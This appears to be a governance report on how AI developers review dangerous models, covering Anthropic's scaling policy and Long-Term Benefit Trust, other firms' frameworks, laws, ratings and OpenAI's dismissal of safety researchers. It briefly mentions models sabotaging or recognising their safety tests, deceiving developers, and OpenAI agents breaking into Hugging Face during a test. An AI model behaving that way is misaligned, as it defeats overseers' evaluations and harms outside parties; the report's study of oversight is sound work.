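Much of the policy now depends on when Anthropic considers a model highly capable. That judgment triggers both promises to delay and can make an external review compulsory. In July 2026, version 3.4 narrowed the definition. Under the new version, if AI tools made research far faster but other factors slowed it by the same amount, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

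Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI at an accelerating rate. The company has found this difficult to define, and a constant pace of progress would not count as acceleration. But a model that greatly speeds up research could be dangerous even if progress elsewhere is slowing, for instance if staff come to rely on it to write the code that trains and tests its successor. thezvi reads the October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan. On that reading, the company has a commercial interest in where the threshold lies.

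The board approves such changes and must consult the Trust, but it does not need the Trust's consent, so it could raise the threshold for a mandatory external review even if the trustees objected. A university, by contrast, cannot change the containment levels that NIH sets.

### How the Trust elects directors

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it argued that company law gives directors an incentive to put investors first, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder with no money at stake. The Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim. It must ensure that Anthropic balances interests as a public benefit corporation is expected to.

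*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the Trust's special Class T stock allowed the trustees to elect more directors as time passed and Anthropic raised money. Anthropic promised that the number would reach a majority within four years. The increase was gradual because the company wanted simple governance while it was small, and time to correct mistakes in an experimental design.

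Just before the listing, the board had six members and one empty seat, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on the company's certificate of incorporation.

| Director | Background | Who elected the director |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board | Common stockholders |
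| Yasmin Razavi | Venture investor | Investors with preferred stock |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The Trust |
| Vacant | | The Trust |

Jay Kreps, a technology executive whom the Trust had chosen, left the board in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by October 7. For more than four months, the Trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had chosen only three of its six sitting directors. The certificate let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have decided any other vote in which the Trust's three directors opposed the other three.

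Narasimhan and Liddell also make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article in The Standard. Both have run or helped to run very large organisations, and Narasimhan's industry has long experience of proving to regulators that its products are safe. Neither has a background in AI safety. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention the committee, so it gives the committee no authority of its own over models.

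### The seventh seat

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, describes voting rights after the listing. The Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board (four of seven, according to The Tech Portal). The founders' Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, controls the election of the other three.

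According to HeadTopics, the Trust elects three directors directly, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal of a seventh, whose vote could be decisive. HeadTopics reports that the founders expect to control this committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei. Based on the filing, thezvi also describes one of the Trust's seats as different from the rest.

If this is right, the Trust and the founders can each fill three seats alone, but they must agree on the seventh. The founders could not use that seat to take over the board, because the Trust would not have to nominate their candidate. But without the founders' agreement, the trustees could not give the seat to a determined critic of management, or remove a seventh director who had become too loyal to Amodei. If the two sides failed to agree, the seat could stay empty, which would give the founders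 the advantage if the chief executive can still break ties.

### The trustees and what they know

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees elect new ones. The company still has some influence, since the trustees choose them "in consultation with the company," as Anthropic put it when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment. Trustees hold no Anthropic stock and have no share in its profits. Anthropic pays them only for their time and service.

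None of the current members except the chair was there at the start. Two of the founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, finished their terms when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced. Bernanke joined later that year. His announcement lists four trustees, although Anthropic designed the Trust for five:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who comes from global health
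- Richard Fontaine, a specialist in national security
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court
- Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve

Anthropic told investors that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. But when it announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the four members' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Cuéllar's experience is the closest to AI safety, because he helped lead California's working group on frontier models, which dealt with AI regulation. None of the four is known for technical research on whether a model might deceive its developers or escape their control.

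The Trust once had such a person in Paul Christiano, one of its first trustees, who is now on OpenAI's safety committee. thezvi describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Bernanke's experience running a powerful institution under political pressure is useful to trustees who may one day have to oppose a popular chief executive, but it does not help them tell whether a test has missed a dangerous ability. For that they depend on Anthropic's briefings or outside experts.

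### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic did not want to make an untested arrangement permanent, so the trustees can amend it with the agreement of either the board or the other stockholders. In 2023 the company described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) puts this majority at 85% of voting power, based on an AI model's check of what appears to be an earlier certificate.

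loops found no such override in the certificate that was in force in October 2026. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's own consent as well as large majorities of other stockholders. loops therefore presumed that any override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The certificate also mentions an unpublished voting agreement, which might bind the Trust to choose directors in a certain way. Without these two documents, outsiders cannot tell how secure the trustees' powers are.

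The new share classes changed the balance of power again. thezvi thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but this depends on Class E stock, which gives employees a vote on a few special matters. Employees receive it roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. They may care about the public more than ordinary investors do, but they also work for the managers whom the Trust oversees, and many of their planned donations will be worth more if Anthropic's share price rises.

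Class E and Class F will expire once enough founders have left, and thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. According to The Standard, the board will then divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms. Delaware law normally allows stockholders to remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the certificate provides otherwise. If Anthropic's certificate contained no exception for the Trust, the trustees would have more influence over the board but could no longer replace a director quickly.

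### Ordering a second opinion

In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust its first formal powers over the safety evidence. The trustees can require an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The company must also brief them regularly on training, test results and safeguards.

Anthropic's reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and must understand how such tests can mislead. Neither a reviewing organisation nor the people who do the work can have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also cannot be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on working for AI developers. The commercial firms that run biosafety committees for hospitals depend on their clients in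 the same way.

Reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic has a legal reason to withhold, although the company may divide the sections among several reviewers. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their criticisms, including of how Anthropic treated them. A review requested by the Trust can be public or private.

Without such a request, Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves important information out of the public version. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the omissions are serious enough. Anthropic judges whether the model is highly capable.

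None of this lets the trustees hold back a model. Amodei and the RSO have already approved the report by the time the Trust receives it. The reviewer gets it within a week of that and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. For now, a reviewer could publish severe criticism and Anthropic could keep selling the model, although the directors would find the problem much harder to ignore.

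### Choosing directors or stopping a launch

In 2023 Anthropic expected its board to make the important decisions, and expected the directors to decide differently because most of them would answer to the Trust. It never meant the Trust itself to decide on individual launches. Directors choose the chief executive, approve changes to the safety policy and can tell management to spend more on security. A committee with only a veto can't do any of that, and it reviews a model near the end of development, when the company has already promised it to customers, as happened with Tarn's committee.

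The trustees' power to appoint directors also gives them influence over decisions that nobody thinks to submit for approval. Directors who care about safety can ask why staff are using an untested model, even if no rule requires a vote on internal use. And the trustees don't have to understand every test result, as long as they choose directors who will insist on understanding them.

But the directors the Trust has chosen have legal duties to Anthropic and its stockholders and are not the Trust's delegates, so they may disagree with the trustees about a launch. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told HeadTopics' source that the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point. A veto is a more limited power than choosing directors, but a more certain one, because its holder doesn't need to persuade anyone else.

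Speed is an even bigger problem. The trustees would have to find qualified people to replace up to three directors, and the new directors would have to understand the evidence before they could order a delay. The Trust left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months when there was no emergency. It could act faster in a crisis, but companies often launch models within weeks of the final tests.

Directors may give in to the Trust before it removes anyone, but only if they believe the trustees would do it, and the trustees have no public record of removing a director. Anthropic could solve the speed problem by letting the Trust delay a release for, say, 30 days, the time its policy allows an external reviewer. The trustees would then have an alternative to replacing the board, and the board could still make the final decision.

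### A new model and a late review

Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in May and finishes training a much stronger model in June. The Responsible Scaling Officer approved the model's development, the board did not have to vote on it, and the Trust heard about it in a briefing.

Anthropic's researchers start using the model in June to run large numbers of experiments without supervision. If the company determines that the model could pose much greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, such as the risk that the model sabotages its own safety tests, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The researchers can keep using the model in the meantime.

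The public launch is set for August. Because the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic has to publish an analysis of its risks at launch. At a briefing in July, two trustees ask whether the model could have behaved well in the tests only because it recognised them as tests. The RSO thinks the evidence is good enough. The trustees can share their doubts with Amodei and the directors, any of whom could ask the board to discuss a delay. If nobody does, the launch goes ahead.

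Amodei and the RSO approve the next Risk Report in October. The trustees ask for an external review by a reviewer they have approved in advance, and she publishes her comments in November. She agrees that the tests were weak and recommends new ones. By then customers have been using the model for three months, and the researchers have been using it for five.

The trustees would have had a vote only if Anthropic had judged the industry-wide risk to be high and had relied mainly on its rivals' conduct to justify going ahead. Even then, the vote would have concerned the October report. The trustees' best chance to influence this model was the July briefing, when they had questions but no evidence of their own.

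### The six tests

| Test | RSO | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Weak: a staff post with no stated protection | Mixed: the Trust and the founders each control three seats, and the seventh appears to need both | Fairly strong: trustees choose their successors after consulting Anthropic |
| Money and employment | Weak: known holders are founders with billions of dollars in stock | Mixed: two of the directors are executives | Strong: no stock or profit share |
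| Information | Strong: direct access to staff and evidence | Mixed: Risk Reports and quarterly updates on suspected violations | Mixed: briefings and the right to an external review |
| Power and override | Approves models and shares the final decision on risk with the chief executive | Can overrule management and dismiss the chief executive | Elects directors and must approve some Risk Reports, but founders and employees may be able to overrule it |
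| Timing of review | During development and before release | Usually after management has decided | Usually after management has decided |
| Disclosure | Risk Reports explain the decisions | No regular account of votes | No regular account of votes or advice |

The best-informed people at Anthropic have the most to gain from a launch, and the trustees, who don't benefit from it, are the last to learn about it. The Trust's right to an external review reduces this information gap, but the trustees would need to see the results before a release to close it.

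The founders' votes prevent impatient stockholders from replacing Anthropic's board over a delayed model, but the company must still pay its bills. The Tech Portal reported that it had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. Trustees can disregard these figures when they judge a model, but the directors they elect are responsible for keeping the company solvent.

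Anthropic discloses more about its reasoning than OpenAI's committee or Google's councils do. It has to acknowledge every redaction in a Risk Report, and about once a year it commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. Staff can also see more than the public, although version 3.4 reduced the number who see the complete reports. Anthropic used to share these with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 of its roughly 5,300 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions.

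The Trust is more secretive. It does not have to make public filings, and Anthropic's announcements about new and departing trustees do not mention any disagreement with management. A trustee could spend a year objecting to a model and then leave at the end of a term without the public learning of the objections.

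## Other developers and the rules on internal review

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each described a body or officer whose job is to review dangerous models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon leave decisions about such models mostly to senior executives, and xAI has not said publicly who makes them. Laws in California and the EU, and from 2027 in New York, mostly require large developers to explain their internal arrangements and keep to them. The White House Accord of September 2026 has stronger provisions, including one for an independent board committee, but nobody can enforce them.

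### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta published the current version, its second, in April 2026 together with a safety report on its Muse Spark model, according to its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

Two people, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, have a formal part in the decision. Staff usually test a version of the model without its safeguards, and the two then assign the model a risk level, which determines the protections it needs. Once the protections are in place, staff assess the remaining risk. The research or product teams review that assessment, joined by "a multidisciplinary team of reviewers as needed." Either the officer or the director can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model.

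A later passage gives the Chief AI Officer more power by requiring that officer's approval for every deployment. The director can probably hold a model back for more work but cannot release it alone. The officer also supervises the director, so could presumably overrule a request for delay.

When Alexandr Wang became Chief AI Officer in 2025, he also took charge of the lab that builds Meta's most advanced models. Final approval therefore belongs to an executive whose own work depends on the launch. Jared Kaplan was in a similar position as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but he had to make the main risk decisions with the chief executive.

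The framework contains some checks on this officer. He must give the director enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment." Every launch at Meta goes through a company-wide risk review, and an internal governance team periodically examines how the product teams manage risk. But Meta does not say who runs the launch review or whether the reviewers can refuse a launch. Employees can report violations anonymously, but the reports go to the Chief AI Officer and the director as well as the governance team, so a complaint about either of them would reach the person it concerns.

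Meta's board has a general duty to provide "oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance," but the framework's accountability section does not mention a board committee for AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, holds a majority of the votes, so the directors depend on him for their seats, as Alphabet's directors do on Google's founders.

Meta promises that its preparedness reports on each release will include test results, the reasons for deployment and the internal process that recommended it. If Meta describes that process in detail, readers may learn who reviewed a particular model, even though the framework does not list the reviewers.

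### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has the same title as OpenAI's legal framework but is a separate document. Microsoft checks its most advanced models for early signs of danger at four points: during and after the first and largest phase of training, after later training, and before deployment. Worrying results lead to a deeper assessment. Experts "independent from the model development team" decide whether to bring in outside testers, so the development team can't block outside testing.

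Microsoft's decision to deploy a model is less independent than the evidence behind it. Staff send the results to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)" and recommend deployment if they think three conditions hold. The safeguards must have brought the risk down to low or medium, the benefits must outweigh the remaining risk, and the planned release must be secure. The executives make the final decision and also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to find out what the model could do.

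Microsoft does not name these executives or limit who their delegates can be. Its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists Natasha Crampton in that role. She may also approve models, but the framework does not specify whether she does.

Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough. It also places its framework under "independent internal audit and board oversight," but does not name a committee. In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft gave the board's Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee oversight of responsible AI. Responsible AI covers much more than whether a particular model is safe to release, and the committee also oversees many other subjects.

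Under Amazon's 2025 *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, a test result above one of the company's danger thresholds goes to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Amazon's "senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go decision."

One of those recipients has a direct interest in the launch. The security chief could offset that interest, but the framework does not specify who counts as senior leadership or whether the security chief has a vote. It does not mention the board or a separate review body. Amazon tests models during training but promises only to withhold deployment if the safeguards fail, so its leaders could let training continue without breaking the framework.

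### xAI

Elon Musk's company, xAI, says in its June 2026 framework that it will develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable (xAI, 2026). On paper, this commitment is broader than Amazon's because it covers training and internal use as well as release.

xAI does not identify who decides that a risk is acceptable. The governance section of its framework is two sentences long and refers to "internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws," including legal and compliance reviews. A passage on incidents mentions "risk owners" who are responsible for reducing particular risks, but does not give their names or job titles. The framework does not mention a review body or the board.

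| Company | Who approves a release | Separate review of the evidence | Board's role in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | A mixed team "as needed," plus a company-wide launch review | General oversight of compliance |
| Microsoft | Unnamed executive officers or their delegates | Experts outside the development team decide on outside testing; internal audit | Oversight, with no committee named |
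| Amazon | "Senior leadership" | None named | None mentioned |
| xAI | Not published | Legal and compliance reviews | None mentioned |

None of the four companies has publicly described a review body that rates as strong on appointment or money under the six tests. The reviewers they describe are mostly employees. Apart from general rules against retaliation at Meta and Microsoft, the companies give these employees no protection from the executives who approve the model.

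### State laws that ask for a description

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes," meaning their tests, safeguards and reviews. The act requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees but no particular governance body. A company in which one executive approves every model can therefore comply by describing that arrangement and following it.

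Because a company must follow its published framework, it breaks the law if the framework requires a committee's approval and it releases a model without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $1 million every eight minutes.

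This system gives companies a reason to promise little. Meta has published that a release needs the Chief AI Officer's approval, so California's attorney general could ask for proof of that approval. xAI names no one whom a manager could bypass. Its previous framework, from December 2025, states that it complies with the California act (xAI, 2025), but the attorney general could argue that two sentences do not amount to a description. If two sentences are enough, the act is a very weak test of internal review.

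Microsoft's change log offers some evidence of how companies respond to these rules. In it, Microsoft cites the laws in California and New York and the EU code as background to its February 2026 update. Microsoft added two categories of risk and changed how often it repeats tests and updates the framework. None of the listed changes creates a review body or strengthens an existing one, although a final item covers unspecified edits "for clarity and transparency."

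OpenAI separates its legal duties from its own practices more openly. When it published its legal framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework also contains internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's act, so it also relies on published frameworks and does not require companies to set up an independent safety committee. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Officials who read these frameworks regularly may be quicker to notice when one does not name a decision-maker.

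Illinois's Senate Bill 315 instead provides for audits from 2028. An auditor can compare a company's published procedure with its records, for instance by checking whether the right executive saw the test results before approving a launch. This could catch a company that ignored its own reviewers. It would not help reviewers who can only advise, because a company that hears their advice and rejects it has followed the procedure.

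### The EU code's model of a good structure

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about who inside a company should do what. Signing is voluntary, and developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

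Signatories must define who is responsible for managing severe risks "across all levels of the organisation," and give those people "appropriate resources." Resources include staff, money, information and computing power. The code then describes a structure that regulators will presume to be good enough. Its main parts are:

- a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, that oversees how the company manages risk;
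- executives who are responsible for managing particular risks;
- at least one senior executive who monitors this work and does not also run research or product development;
- someone responsible for checking that the system works, with support from internal audit or an equivalent.

The code comes closer than the state laws to requiring an independent body, but a company can choose a different structure if it can justify it. The rule about the monitoring executive addresses a conflict of interest found at several developers. Meta's Chief AI Officer could not fill this post while running the lab, and neither could Kaplan while helping to lead Anthropic's research. Meta and Anthropic could satisfy the rule by giving the job to someone else, but that person might have less influence.

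Companies writing their own frameworks can draw on an example that METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code's safety chapter. OpenAI's legal framework has a section called "Allocation of responsibility for risk management," which closely matches the code's language. xAI's framework uses the chapter's terms for analysing risk but has no such section. Signatories must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so xAI may have told regulators more than it has told the public.

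Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is a far greater threat than a fine in California. But the fine is for breaking the AI Act, which does not itself require a board committee. A company without one would probably face a large penalty only if it had other serious failings.

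### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the executives' companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI and also develops models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

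The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control. Staff must monitor models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from accidentally hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

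The committee's direct contact with the auditor is the most useful part of the accord. OpenAI's committee has sometimes had to rely on management's briefings, but a board committee that also hears from an outside tester can compare the two accounts. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the committee must make sure the company fixes any problems the reports identify. However, the accord does not give the committee the power to stop a release while the company fixes them.

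"Independent" could also mean less than it suggests. If companies apply the stock exchanges' definition, a director with a large shareholding qualifies. Zuckerberg could use his votes to choose every member of Meta's committee and still call it independent. Each company can also choose its own auditor, since the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly and develop shared standards, which could fill some of these gaps.

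In the December 2025 ratings, four of the six signatories (Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) scored 10% or less for having a board-level risk committee. None of the six scored more than 25% for internal audit, which resembles the accord's second layer.

OpenAI already had its Safety and Security Committee, although this is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the business's board. Anthropic disclosed its safety and risk committee in October. The Trust elected both members, so neither owes his seat to management. Google's published account of its governance forums includes no equivalent committee, and neither do Meta's and xAI's frameworks. All of these documents predate the accord. Any of these companies could show it has complied by publishing its committee's charter and members' names.

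There is no penalty for failing to do so. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. The text allows for lawmakers or regulators to adopt its measures later. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name anyone or explain how it would work.

| Rule | Must a review body exist? | Must it be independent? | Penalty |
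|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, the company describes its own governance | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, the company describes its own governance | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Responsibilities must be assigned; a board committee or similar body helps to show compliance | Yes, in the structure that regulators presume is adequate | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million for breaking the AI Act |
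| White House Accord | Yes, an internal team and a board committee | The committee and the outside auditor | None |

None of these rules both requires an independent body and penalizes developers for ignoring it. The NIH Guidelines do both for biology, at least for institutions that want federal grants, though they require only two outside members. In AI, only OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general give officials a say over the powers of a particular committee.

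### What the outside ratings measure

The most detailed rating of developers' governance comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares twelve companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria, including whether the company has a risk officer, an advisory committee, an internal audit function and a board committee.

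The median score for governance was 20%. Nine of the twelve companies appear below, with examples of what earned them credit.

| Company | Governance score | Examples of what the raters credited |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | Responsible Scaling Officer; Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 38% | Management risk committee; yearly external audits |
| OpenAI | 35% | Safety Advisory Group; board committee |
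| Microsoft | 25% | Executives with assigned responsibility for risk; internal audit |
| Nvidia | 23% | Risk teams with authority to intervene; safety drills |
| Amazon | 21% | Clear rules for deciding on deployment |
| xAI | 16% | Detailed plans for responding to incidents |
| Meta | 15% | Clear rules for deciding on deployment |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | System for tracking risks |

Naver scored 18%, and two smaller developers, Magic and Cohere, scored 10% and 7%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between that figure and the median was wider for governance than for any of the other three areas in the study. Companies already have working examples of how to set up a review committee, even if they may not yet know how to measure every danger from a model.

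Naver's framework, for example, gives the final decision on risk to the board or its risk management committee. The researchers found that chief executives at most of the other companies kept wide discretion over whether to release a model.

The ratings measure how well a company documents its governance, which is only partly a measure of independence. G42 scored higher than OpenAI partly because of a committee made up of its general counsel, its head of technology risk and its two most senior responsible-AI staff. All four are employees, so the committee would do badly on the test of money and employment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory committee, even though management can reject its advice. It scored 50% on a separate criterion for challenging management.

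The researchers acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement, that it measured whether a commitment existed and not how good it was, and that companies may not do what they have written. Some scores are also out of date. Meta's second framework, for instance, describes a director responsible for risk.

The *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, covers more than the frameworks. A panel of outside experts grades the companies using evidence the institute collects on more than thirty indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received an overall C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. That edition covered eight companies and did not include Microsoft or Amazon.

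An overall grade is a poor guide to whether reviewers can resist management, because it also reflects other things, such as the harm current products cause. A company could raise its grade by publishing more test results even if its chief executive kept the final say on every model.

Google DeepMind objected to both organisations' earlier ratings in July 2025, telling the Guardian that they did not cover all of its safety work. This is a fair criticism of any rating based largely on public documents, and DeepMind's 12% for governance may well understate the company's internal governance. But outsiders can only credit arrangements that Google has made public.

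## What reviewers are told and by whom

The directors and trustees who oversee a company's models see more than outside raters do, but most of their information comes from managers who want to release those models. Information can also reach them without going through management, either from employees who report to the board or from external assessors, meaning outside organisations with access to a developer's models, records or staff. OpenAI cast doubt on employee reporting in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers, and expanded external assessment in November, when it signed agreements with four assessors.

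### Management's briefings

Managers can steer a committee without telling it anything false, because they choose which results it sees, when it sees them and how to describe them. Suppose staff test a model's hacking ability in five ways, and one test gives a much more alarming result than the others. Managers could accurately report the average of the five, but the committee needs the worst result, since an attacker will use whichever method works.

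A briefing could give directors either of two figures for the same software, and they would come away with very different impressions. One is that the software blocks 99% of dangerous requests. The other is that someone who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success.

A committee with a veto can refuse to decide until it sees more information. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had often done so. But members can't ask for information they don't know exists, such as the results of a test nobody has told them about. Directors also run little legal risk by not asking, because Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on their officers' reports.

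Somebody has to select the evidence reviewers see, because there is far too much for them to read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Part-time directors could not read such records themselves either, so they need someone who doesn't gain from the launch to do it.

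### Reports from employees

The staff who run the tests know about any result that reviewers aren't told about. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, according to Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees*. They also wanted companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk. The next month, OpenAI confirmed it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands*. It also said its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

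OpenAI's board had announced an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors that March, and the Preparedness Framework adds a channel for reporting suspected violations of the framework. At Anthropic, reports of violations go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board gets quarterly updates on them. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed anonymous reports and let reports about the officer go to the directors. Google DeepMind's staff can use Google's general helpline, which also handles ordinary breaches of the company's code of conduct. The people who answer it may not know whether a weak biological-weapons test is serious.

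California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to let certain employees report anonymously and to send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

This is the most direct legal route from a worried engineer to a board, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The report must concern a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer's concern that a test was too easy might not qualify. If only three people ran the test, their manager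 can probably guess who reported it.

The law also does not always require developers to show employees' reports to the people who review models. Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman of the SSC are also directors of OpenAI's business, so they should see the reports. Kolter and Paul Christiano are only observers on that board, though Kolter must receive whatever its directors regularly get. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the company has no duty under the act to show them the reports. At Google, the duty applies to the developer's own officers and directors, and it is unclear whether that includes Alphabet's board.

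A company could also receive a report in April, launch the model in May and tell its directors about the report in June without breaking this quarterly reporting rule.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety there. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had helped lead the programme that produces OpenAI's safety cases.

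On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals, and OpenAI's communications about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to give assessors the access it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

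OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the dismissed researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Financial Express reported that OpenAI also denied dismissing them for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons. It did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation or to communication with METR.

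Korbak's account contradicts that last point. He said publicly that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

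Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and senior executives, and he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three denied leaking a story about a less monitorable design to The Information, a technology news site. They also wrote that nobody at OpenAI had raised with them a rumour about a shared board-level memo.

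Much of the dispute depends on whether the rules were as clear as OpenAI says. The researchers wrote that during the Hugging Face investigation, "internal policies were being developed in real time." OpenAI could support its case by publishing the rules that applied on the relevant dates, even if privacy prevented it from discussing what each person did. Unless it does, outsiders have no good way to choose between the two accounts.

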